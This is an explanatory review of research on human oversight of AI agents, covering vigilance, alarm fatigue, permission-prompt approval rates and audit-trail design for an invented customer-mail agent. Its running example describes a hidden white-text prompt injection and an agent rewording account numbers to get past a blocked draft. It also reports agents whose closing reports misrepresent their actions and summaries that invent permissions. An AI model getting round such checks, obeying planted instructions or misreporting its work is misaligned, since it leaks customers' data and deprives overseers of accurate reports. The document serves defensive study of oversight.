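In a four-month study at an international airport, Buser and colleagues had 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to 20 minutes. They measured detection with software that projects pictures of prohibited items onto X-rays of real bags. The hit rate stayed stable at low and average workloads but fell over time when screeners had to process many images per minute. An earlier study of airport data found the same pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the hit rate fell from 94% to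 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

The four-month study provides less evidence about a full hour of screening, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) found no decline over 60 minutes in a simulation, with or without breaks, though people who took breaks were less distressed.

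Some researchers go further and argue that laboratories create the decrement by forcing people to keep watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* disputes this, citing realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at noticing critical events over time. Drivers in automated cars and radar operators wait for something to happen, much like an engineer watching a live dashboard of agent activity. A reviewer working through a queue of alerts is more like a radiologist, who works through a series of cases at their own pace. For the reviewer, a demanding hourly quota is probably a bigger risk than a long session.

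### Targets that almost never appear

The evidence on rare targets is stronger. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

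When targets are rare, people searching images need more evidence before they report a target, and they stop looking sooner. Eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that they also look at fewer of the objects in each image. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people who almost always answer "no target" may also start giving that answer too quickly out of habit.

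*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that researchers published mainly the striking results. Caruso, Fox and colleagues still expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

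Expertise offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing the effect in trained radiologists and American airport officers.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of cases. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a baggage-screening phone game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have much less at stake than professional screeners. Still, leaks occur in 0.01% of the company's runs, so a reviewer reading random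 runs would be looking for something at least ten times rarer than most of the items players missed.

If she reads only alerts, the prevalence she faces is the monitor's precision, which is 0.9% for monitor A and 6.5% for monitor B. Low precision therefore takes up her time and may also make her miss more real leaks. If she overlooked 30% of the leaks among monitor A's alerts and 15% among monitor B's, she would find about 67 leaks with A and 60 with B. Monitor A's advantage would shrink from 25 leaks to about seven, and each extra leak would take more than 100 hours of checking to find.

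#### Why honest feedback can backfire

Feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers, but it can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants were told after every case whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that "no target" was correct, so people learn how rare targets are and become stricter about reporting one. A reviewer who learns the outcome of every alert from monitor A will find that more than 99% were false alarms.

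Misleading feedback can reverse the effect. In one mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerating how many cancers people had missed made them report too many. A company that used this method for long would probably lose its reviewers' trust.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe's team tried, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also raised false alarms. A company can similarly plant test cases, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

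### Alarms that need no action

In an intensive care unit, monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level crosses a limit. Some alarms are false, for example because a sensor has come loose. Others, which *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* calls nonactionable, are correct but need no response, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers.

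Fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms are actionable, according to earlier studies cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*. Many articles instead say that 86% to 99.5% of alarms are false, including *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, which took that range from earlier publications and did not measure it. The two figures may describe different things, because a correct alarm that needs no action isn't false. Anyone comparing monitors for agents would need to know which of the two a supplier has counted.

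Staff who hear too many false alarms may respond late, badly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* attributes to the US Food and Drug Administration a count of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004. That count can't distinguish nurses who had stopped responding because of earlier false alarms from nurses who were busy with another patient.

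#### What an override means

Hospital prescribing software provides better records because it logs what doctors do after each warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts who checked the overrides judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, so a high override rate does not necessarily indicate severe alert fatigue. The results depended heavily on the type of alert and the hospital.

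Doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The most common reasons they gave were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). If the doctors did what they wrote, most of the overridden warnings still influenced the patient's care.

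A large teaching hospital recorded 38,409 warnings about very severe drug interactions, and prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two types of blood thinner produced 49.8% of the warnings. Correcting the rule for that combination could have removed up to half of the interruptions and would be much easier than making prescribers more attentive.

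Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied practices that had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining warnings. Experts examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often and judged nearly a third inappropriate. Some of those put patients at increased risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

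One hospital required doctors to call a pharmacist, listen to the reasons for a drug interaction warning and get a password that changed daily before they could override it. Doctors still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, according to *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. The procedure did ensure that they knew about the danger when they went ahead.

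The share of alerts that reviewers dismiss is a poor measure of alert fatigue. Because 93.5% of monitor B's alerts are false, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 93.5% of them. To find out whether an actual reviewer is also dismissing leaks, the company needs someone else to check a sample of the alerts she dismissed.

### What security analysts call a false positive

Companies employ analysts in security operations centres to check alerts about possible attacks on their computers. For the qualitative study *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) asked such analysts about their alarms. The figure in the title reflects the analysts' experience rather than a measured error rate.

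Many of the alarms that analysts call false positives are what the researchers call benign triggers. The tool correctly flagged the behaviour it was built to detect, but someone had a legitimate reason for it, such as an administrator testing the network.

The company's monitor will have the same problem. Suppose it flags an email that gives customer A the account number of customer B, but the two are married and B has agreed to share the account. The monitor read the email correctly, and a more capable model would also flag it unless it could see B's consent. Reviewers should record whether each false alarm occurred because the monitor misread something or lacked context, because the company can fix missing context by giving the monitor more information. Alahmadi and colleagues similarly conclude that tools should produce alarms that analysts can interpret, which would reduce burnout and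 improve decisions.

Analysts who make the right decision may still struggle to explain it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. In 83% of cases, the employees correctly judged whether the alarm pointed to a real problem, but they could rarely give a correct justification.

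The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from only 12 people at one centre. But the missing justifications are a serious problem for an audit trail. If a reviewer closes an alert about the email to customer A and the customer complains the next day, an auditor will want to know why the reviewer thought the email was harmless. A record containing only "false positive, closed 14:20" gives the auditor little to check.

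### Relying on the automation

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial plants "may expand rather than eliminate problems with the human operator." Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. The operator loses practice at the task but still has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most.

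Bainbridge's paper is an argument with no new experiment. She relied partly on Mackworth's work to claim that people can't watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. The later field studies suggest that limit is too general, but they don't weaken her point about lost practice.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review of experimental evidence by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, describes two related failures. Complacency means checking the automation too little, and it appears mainly when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Automation bias means giving the automation's advice too much weight, which leads people to miss problems it didn't flag and to follow wrong advice. Both affect experts as well as novices. Practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't reliably prevent automation bias.

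This is a particular concern for the random runs that reviewers read to find leaks the monitor missed. If the screen shows "monitor: no problem found" above each of these runs, a reviewer may skim them, and the company will underestimate how much its monitor misses. It would be safer to hide the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own, and to mix random runs with alerts so that she can't tell from a run's place in the queue whether the monitor flagged it.

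### When hospitals cut the number of alarms

Hospitals have tried many ways to reduce the number of alarms, usually successfully. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* describes an American study in which staff adjusted the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by 15%. Nonactionable alarms fell by 43%, reportedly without compromising patient safety. Other projects in the review taught nurses to manage alarms and reported fewer alarms or less alarm fatigue.

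Showing that patients are better off is much harder. Missed emergencies are rare, so a single unit could easily have none before the change and none after it. If 300 patients pass through a unit after the change and none comes to harm, the risk of harm could still be up to 1%, by the rule of three. Fewer alarms and no obvious harm are encouraging, but they can't establish that nurses noticed more of the emergencies.

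The same confusion could arise with agents. If the company switched from monitor A to monitor B, it could report 89% fewer alerts and much happier reviewers, but it would also flag fewer leaks. Whether the change helped customers depends on how many of the flagged leaks reviewers recognise and act on, and the number of alerts doesn't measure that.

Much of the research has also focused on preventing technically false alarms, such as those caused by bad sensor readings. This was the aim of most of the 69 publications examined in *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*. The review concludes that the evidence is strong that software can relieve alarm fatigue, but it calls for more work on correct alarms that need no action. Benign triggers in security are similar, and removing either kind requires knowledge of the patient or the company.

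Nurses could often remove such alarms by adjusting the limits for each patient. But *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) points out that they might not, because they have other work and already have alarm fatigue. A company that expects its reviewers to improve the monitor's rules in their spare time will probably have the same problem, so it should give someone paid hours for that work.

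### How similar these jobs are to reviewing agents

The table compares how often a real target appears and how long people spend on each case. The figures for agents come from the invented company.

| Task | Share of cases with a target | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Airport X-rays in the four-month study | About 2% with a projected item | Up to 20 seconds |
| Breast screening in England | About 1% | Median of 36 seconds |
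| Monitor A's alerts | 0.9% | 5 minutes |
| Monitor B's alerts | 6.5% | 5 minutes |
| Random agent runs | 0.01% | 1 minute |

Breast screening is the closest match for monitor A's alerts because targets are about equally rare and readers set their own pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance tests use signals that quickly disappear, while a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. A trace also stays in view, so the finding that experts can work for two hours without missing more cancers may apply to agent reviewers better than Mackworth's results do.

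Experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that a medical image contains something abnormal, according to Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, but nobody can do that with 100 spans of text. To recognise the leak in the email to customer A, a reviewer has to compare an account number in one span with a customer record in another, and may have to remember the number while looking for the record. The National Academies list demands on memory among the conditions in which people's sensitivity declines during a long watch. Showing the email and the relevant records side by side would reduce that demand.

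Airport screening is a better comparison than tumour detection for cases like customer C's, because smugglers deliberately hide things, as he did when he put his instruction in white text. Unlike a smuggler's bag, though, an agent's trace may contain a written explanation of why the agent's actions were harmless, either in the model's reasoning or in its summary of what it did.

The biggest difference may be what each organisation learns about its mistakes. English screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women in the study, and another 2,046 developed symptoms that led to a diagnosis within three years. Screening therefore found about 81% of the known cancers, though some of the others may not have been visible when the women were screened. The company can't make the same calculation for leaks, because many of those its reviewers miss will never be discovered.

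## Evidence on people who supervise AI agents

Research on people who supervise AI agents is much newer, and most of it concerns programmers. The largest set of data comes from permission prompts, in which an agent stops and asks a person to allow an action. Employee 311 answered such a prompt when she approved the email to customer A.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked before doing either by default. Users accept 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and about half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves shell commands in advance, often one broad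 enough to allow almost anything.

A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands they are asked to approve are probably harmless. Suppose two developers are each asked to approve 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. The first refuses all 10, along with 290 harmless commands she doesn't want. The second refuses 300 harmless commands and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of the commands. To tell the developers apart, someone has to know which commands were dangerous and count how many of those each developer approved.

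Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission requests by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission requests. This difference is weak evidence of reflexive approval, because a user may reject a plan when she prefers another approach but will rarely care how the agent lists the files in a folder.

Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's next stop. Anthropic takes these results as a sign that experienced users keep watching and step in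 when necessary.

Users may interrupt more because they have become more watchful, but a user who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt the agent to stop anything, so some of the increase would happen anyway. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly mundane. In 32% of cases the user wanted to add missing information or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

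Interrupting the agent does little to prevent the leaked email, because sending it takes a moment and nobody can recall it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, and gives emailing a customer as an example. The customer-mail agent takes this kind of action routinely.

### What developers say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." These figures are only a rough guide, because people probably understate their own carelessness and the researchers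 recruited partly through their contacts and social media.

About three quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, their overall approval rate is an even weaker measure of how they handle dangerous requests.

Salerno and colleagues also found that 57.9% of respondents wanted a persistent record or audit log, but 42.1% sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. So even if a company provides a log, the people who wanted it might seldom open it.

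One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. Employee 311 could have had the same difficulty with draft 2 after the runtime blocked draft 1.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal, follow a rapid stream of plans and tool calls, and judge each request as an expert would. After approving many requests in a row, she stops paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she loses the skill she needs to recognise a bad step, as Bainbridge argued of plant operators.

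Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible risk in using people's approval to train AI models, as developers often do. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next user's job harder. The paper doesn't show that this has happened. Salerno and colleagues give a related warning about software that learns a user's permission preferences from her past clicks, since those clicks may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

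The paper gives weak evidence for approval fatigue. It cites Anthropic's post with the 93% figure, a working paper about traps for AI agents, an anonymous website about coding with agents, and a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising drones. An approval rate can't establish fatigue, for the reason given above, and the drone study predates these AI agents by a decade.

The evidence on lost skills is also mostly indirect. It includes an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In a more relevant study, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

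Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and relies on the user to authorise its actions while keeping track of a plan with many steps. The distinction is reasonable, but only measurements over months could show whether people adapt anyway.

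### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic published much more direct evidence in the same month. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, in which a language model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

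The testers therefore approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the harmless ones they approved, but if it was 97%, as it is for ordinary users, the danger made only a small difference to their answers.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say that it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

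Adding these testers to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers refused six commands that auto mode allowed and approved 800 that it blocked.

The experiment is large, but it is one company's study of its own product. The testers also had little reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database were deleted. A developer who might lose a week of her own work would probably read more carefully.

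Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The comparison is observational because users chose their own mode. The difference may partly reflect which users prefer auto mode or which sessions the safety system flags.

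### A simulated day with an overeager assistant

Yan (2026) measured much better performance in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

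| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The group with ten prompts spent about 12 seconds on each, compared with 8 seconds in the group with 18, but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The session was short, though, so fatigue may not have set in.

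The standing rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The group still felt about as much in control as the others. Yan had to recruit extra participants for this group alone, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes. In the group that saw every action, 88% of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, this group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

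Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, possibly in part because people tend to miss rare targets. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unrequested, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Yan's prompts were also in plain language, which may have helped, since a shell command can be hard to read even for a programmer. The company's approvers would also be reading plain language, but only one email in 10,000 would contain a leak, so their detection rate could be closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

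### Faults that leave no visible sign

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an agent has done a task badly, whereas permission prompts test whether they object to an action. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes faulty code that failed the checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them.

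Participants readily identified the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the silent ones, often with high confidence. Many checked the code with generic tests that couldn't have revealed the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it. Time spent reviewing is therefore a poor measure of a review's quality. Employee 311 spent more than six minutes on draft 2, but if she used that time to check only its tone and the delivery date, she had no chance of noticing the account numbers.

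The experiment also gives some evidence on whether highlighting a problem helps, because a failed check tells people that something is wrong. A failed check helps only with problems that software has already detected. Labels that give no evidence of a problem may help less. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

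Explanations could also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased misplaced trust, and they point out that an explanation may be wrong. Neither Yan's experiment nor Anthropic's shows whether a summary or an explanation would have helped, because Yan gave all three groups the same descriptions of the agent's actions, and Anthropic's testers judged the text of a command.

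### A person who catches different errors

In Anthropic's experiment, people added almost nothing to the automated check. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports more favourable results from three experiments in which a scientist worked with a team of agents. The scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that agents working under the team's lead agent introduced. Errors that the scientist caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, compared with 18%, 25% and 22% for the lead agent.

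These shares are modest, but the human often noticed different things from the agents. The agents diagnosed many problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. This difference is a better reason to keep a person involved than a high detection rate would be, because a second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. The evidence comes from only three experiments, and the counts include only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

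An employee may have a similar advantage over a monitor if she knows the customers and can recognize, for example, that two of them share an account. But software is better at spotting a stray account number, because it can check the number against the customer records much faster than she can.

### Approval beforehand or review afterwards

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Some people want to keep requiring a person's approval before any consequential action, while others want automated checks to replace most approvals, with people stepping in or reviewing the work later.

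The best argument for requiring approval before an agent acts is that some harm can't be undone. A reviewer who finds the leaked email the next morning can warn customer C, but can't make his account number private again. The person who set the task also knows what she meant by it, which a model has to infer. When Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which an agent had done something the user hadn't authorised, auto mode missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

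Those who favour automated checks reply that the checks shouldn't be compared with a careful approver, because few people approve carefully. Anthropic uses the 13.6% figure to support this argument, and also argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving every action. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) points out that people can only intervene if they can find unwanted behaviour and respond to it. An agent can also send an email faster than anyone can read it.

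Both sides want people to review some actions but not all of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Mitchell and colleagues don't defend today's stream of prompts either. They want agents to act freely within a defined area, with automated checks for whatever needs no judgement, so that people can save their attention for the rest. They don't think better tools are enough, because a tired or unqualified reviewer will remain a problem however good the screen is. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also treat oversight as more than approval, and include monitoring and steering agents as they work as well as auditing them afterwards.

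Both sides therefore need a way to choose which actions a person should see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and shows that sending her every risky action can be less safe than sending her fewer. For example, suppose she would catch 60% of the dangerous actions if she read 10 requests but only 10% if she read 100. If software picks the 10 most suspicious of the 100 requests and these include 70% of the dangerous actions, she will catch 42% of all the dangerous actions by reading only those 10. If the 10 include fewer than one in six of the dangerous actions, she would do better to read all 100.

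This result shows how much depends on the software's choice, although it is about a model, and Yan's participants didn't improve when they had fewer prompts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by just 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. A company therefore can't tell from an agent's accuracy alone how much review it will need.

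If each of the company's 1,000,000 monthly runs sends one email, approving them all at eight seconds each, as in Yan's study, would take about 2,200 hours. Approvers would stop about 14 of the 100 leaks if they performed like Anthropic's testers, or about 60 if they performed like Yan's participants. The company could instead run monitor B before each email goes out and hold only the 1,070 it flags. Reading those for five minutes each would take 89 hours and could prevent up to 70 leaks, while 99.9% of emails would go out without waiting for a person.

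The other 30 leaks would be left to later review, for which there is less evidence. Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants decided before each action, and Dissanayake's participants checked work they had just asked for. Unlike the company's reviewer, none of them had to open the trace of a stranger's task a day later and work out whether anything went wrong.

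## Designing the review so that people use the trail

Someone who opens the trace of another person's task first has to work out where to look. Google's engineers had the same problem with Dapper. According to Sigelman and colleagues, they could at first use the prototype only with patient help from its developers, so the team built a web interface that people could use on their own.

### From a pattern to a single trace

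The interface takes an engineer from a whole service to one request in five steps:

1. She chooses a service, a time window and a measure, such as response time.
2. She gets a table of all the patterns of calls involving that service, with performance figures she can sort.
3. She picks a pattern and sees a diagram of which services call which.
4. A histogram shows how the measure varies among requests with that pattern, next to example traces from different parts of the range.
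5. She opens one example on a timeline, where she can expand or collapse each branch.

By the time she reads a trace, she knows how common its pattern is and whether this request was typical of it.

The same steps would work for the company's agent. In the table of patterns, the reviewer might see 2,000 runs in which the agent sent an email after a blocked draft. Response time is a poor indicator of leaks, so she could choose a different measure, such as how many customers' records the agent read before emailing one of them. If the agent read only one customer's records in most runs but read those of five or more customers in 30 runs, she would start with one of those 30.

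About 200 engineers used Dapper's interface on a typical weekday, and 750 to 1,000 used it in a typical week, so the average user opened it about one day a week. A company's auditors will probably open its audit trail even less often, so the interface has to make sense to people who have forgotten how it works.

Dapper's users often sent each other links to particular traces. Google's error-reporting service also added such links to its reports whenever Dapper had sampled the request. A company can likewise put a link to the action in every alert, complaint and approval request, so that nobody has to search for it.

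These figures show that engineers used Dapper, but not how much it helped them. The team that reviews advertisements at Google estimated that Dapper's data had helped it improve its response times by two orders of magnitude. But the team was rebuilding one of its services from scratch at the time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Dapper.

### Searching by field

The advertising team had added many of its own notes to its spans, such as status messages and input sizes. It wanted to search them all interactively, but Dapper didn't support that, so the engineers had to write a batch job or open traces one at a time.

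Dapper had only one index, ordered by service, then machine, then time. Google kept to one because the compressed index was only 26% smaller than the traces themselves. The company's agent produces about 51 gigabytes of action records a month, so an index in the same proportion would need about 38 gigabytes. That is small enough for the company to index the recipient, the policy verdict and version, the approver, and the hash of every text the agent read.

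In the search test in *Agent Flight Recorder*, searches by field returned only relevant entries (a precision of 1.0). The text search for the policy check returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant (0.013), and the text search for the delegation returned 13, of which one was relevant (0.077).

The first comparison is a little unfair to text search, because the field search used a rule's name, `destructive_command_check`, while the text search used general words such as `guardrail`. An investigator who knew the name might have found the entry just as fast with a text search. The delegation result is better evidence, because answering that question means following a pointer from one event to another, which a keyword search can't do.

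The designers ran the test only once, on simulated failures, and acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the search software. Their artificial log also had every field filled in correctly, unlike a real log. Even so, the problem with text search gets worse as the log grows. If the company's runtime checks all 10 million tool calls a month, a search for "guardrail" could match every one.

### The reviewer's page

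Search suits an investigator with a question. A reviewer working through a queue needs a page that already has the relevant records on it. For the leaked email, the page might look like this:

```
EMAIL TO CUSTOMER A          12 November 2026, 14:09:01

1  What happened
     Mail server accepted the email. Nobody can recall it.
     [email text]      beside      [records the agent read]
2  Rule
     Outgoing-data rule, version 12: escalate to a person
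     Earlier draft denied at 14:02:24          [compare drafts]
3  Approval
     Employee 311, 14:08:57          [her screen at that moment]
4  Texts the agent used
     Complaint uploaded by customer C (outsider)        [text]
     Customer records                                   [text]
     Task from employee 204                             [text]
5  Full trace: run 4b1f, 8 spans                        [open]
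```

The action and its effect come first because most alerts are false. If the email contains only customer A's own data, the reviewer can close the alert without reading further. Otherwise she reads the rule next. In the comparison of the two drafts, she can see that the account numbers changed from digits to words after the block.

The third part shows her the approval screen exactly as employee 311 saw it, because a description such as "approved by employee" wouldn't reveal whether the account numbers were on the screen.

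The fourth part should show each text as the model received it. Customer C wrote his instruction in white on a white background, so a reviewer who opens the original document won't see it, but it is visible in the plain text the model received. The heading is "Texts the agent used" rather than "Cause" because the provenance graph can't establish which text led to the leak.

If a field is blank, the page should read "not recorded" in that place rather than leave the line out.

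The full trace is one click away for anyone who doubts the page, but it also has to be readable, and that depends on details developers easily neglect. *Instrumenting AI Agents*, a guide from the tracing software vendor Honeycomb, warns that Honeycomb's timeline groups spans by agent name, so agents that share a name become indistinguishable and those without one all appear as "Unknown". The guide also tells developers to copy the error status of a failed tool call to the parent span. Otherwise, a reviewer looking at a collapsed tree wouldn't see that the first attempt to send had failed.

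The page hides the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded her own. She could spend about a minute on each run and record "leak", "clean" or "unsure". The page would then show whether the monitor flagged the run and why, and she could spend another four minutes on it if the run was flagged. This would also let the company mix random runs into the queue without spending five minutes on each.

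Nobody has tested this particular page, and tests of similar ideas are a reason for caution. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a long list of steps with summaries between them missed small errors that had a large effect. Focusing on the steps gave people useful context, but they could also use it to justify relying on the agent too much. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

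Comparing how many known leaks reviewers find with the new and old interfaces is a better test than asking whether they like the new one. Reviewers asked that question would probably have called the new interface a great success.

### Summaries written by a model

A run with 100 kilobytes of text contains roughly 17,000 words, which take more than an hour to read. The UK's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests, each the equivalent of dozens of pages. A 150-word summary takes less than a minute to read, so reviewers will want one, and many will read nothing else.

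The easiest summary to produce is the agent's own closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared what agents planned, did and reported. The reports covered only a small share of the actions, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. They matched the actions reasonably well when an agent kept to its plan, but resembled the plan more when it didn't. Agents' reports are therefore least useful for the runs that reviewers most need to understand, those where the agent departed from its plan. The size of the effect is uncertain because one of the two measurement steps that used language models failed a check against hand coding.

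The customer-mail agent might report, "I wrote to customer A about the late delivery, as requested." That report is accurate but contains nothing about a leak.

A second model that reads the trace isn't biased toward justifying its own plan, but it can still add errors. In an audit, the worst error is a permission that nobody gave. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for such errors in the summaries that agents write when their context fills up and a fresh instance takes over. With two open-weight models on artificial tasks, 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries contained a permission that the record didn't support. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%.

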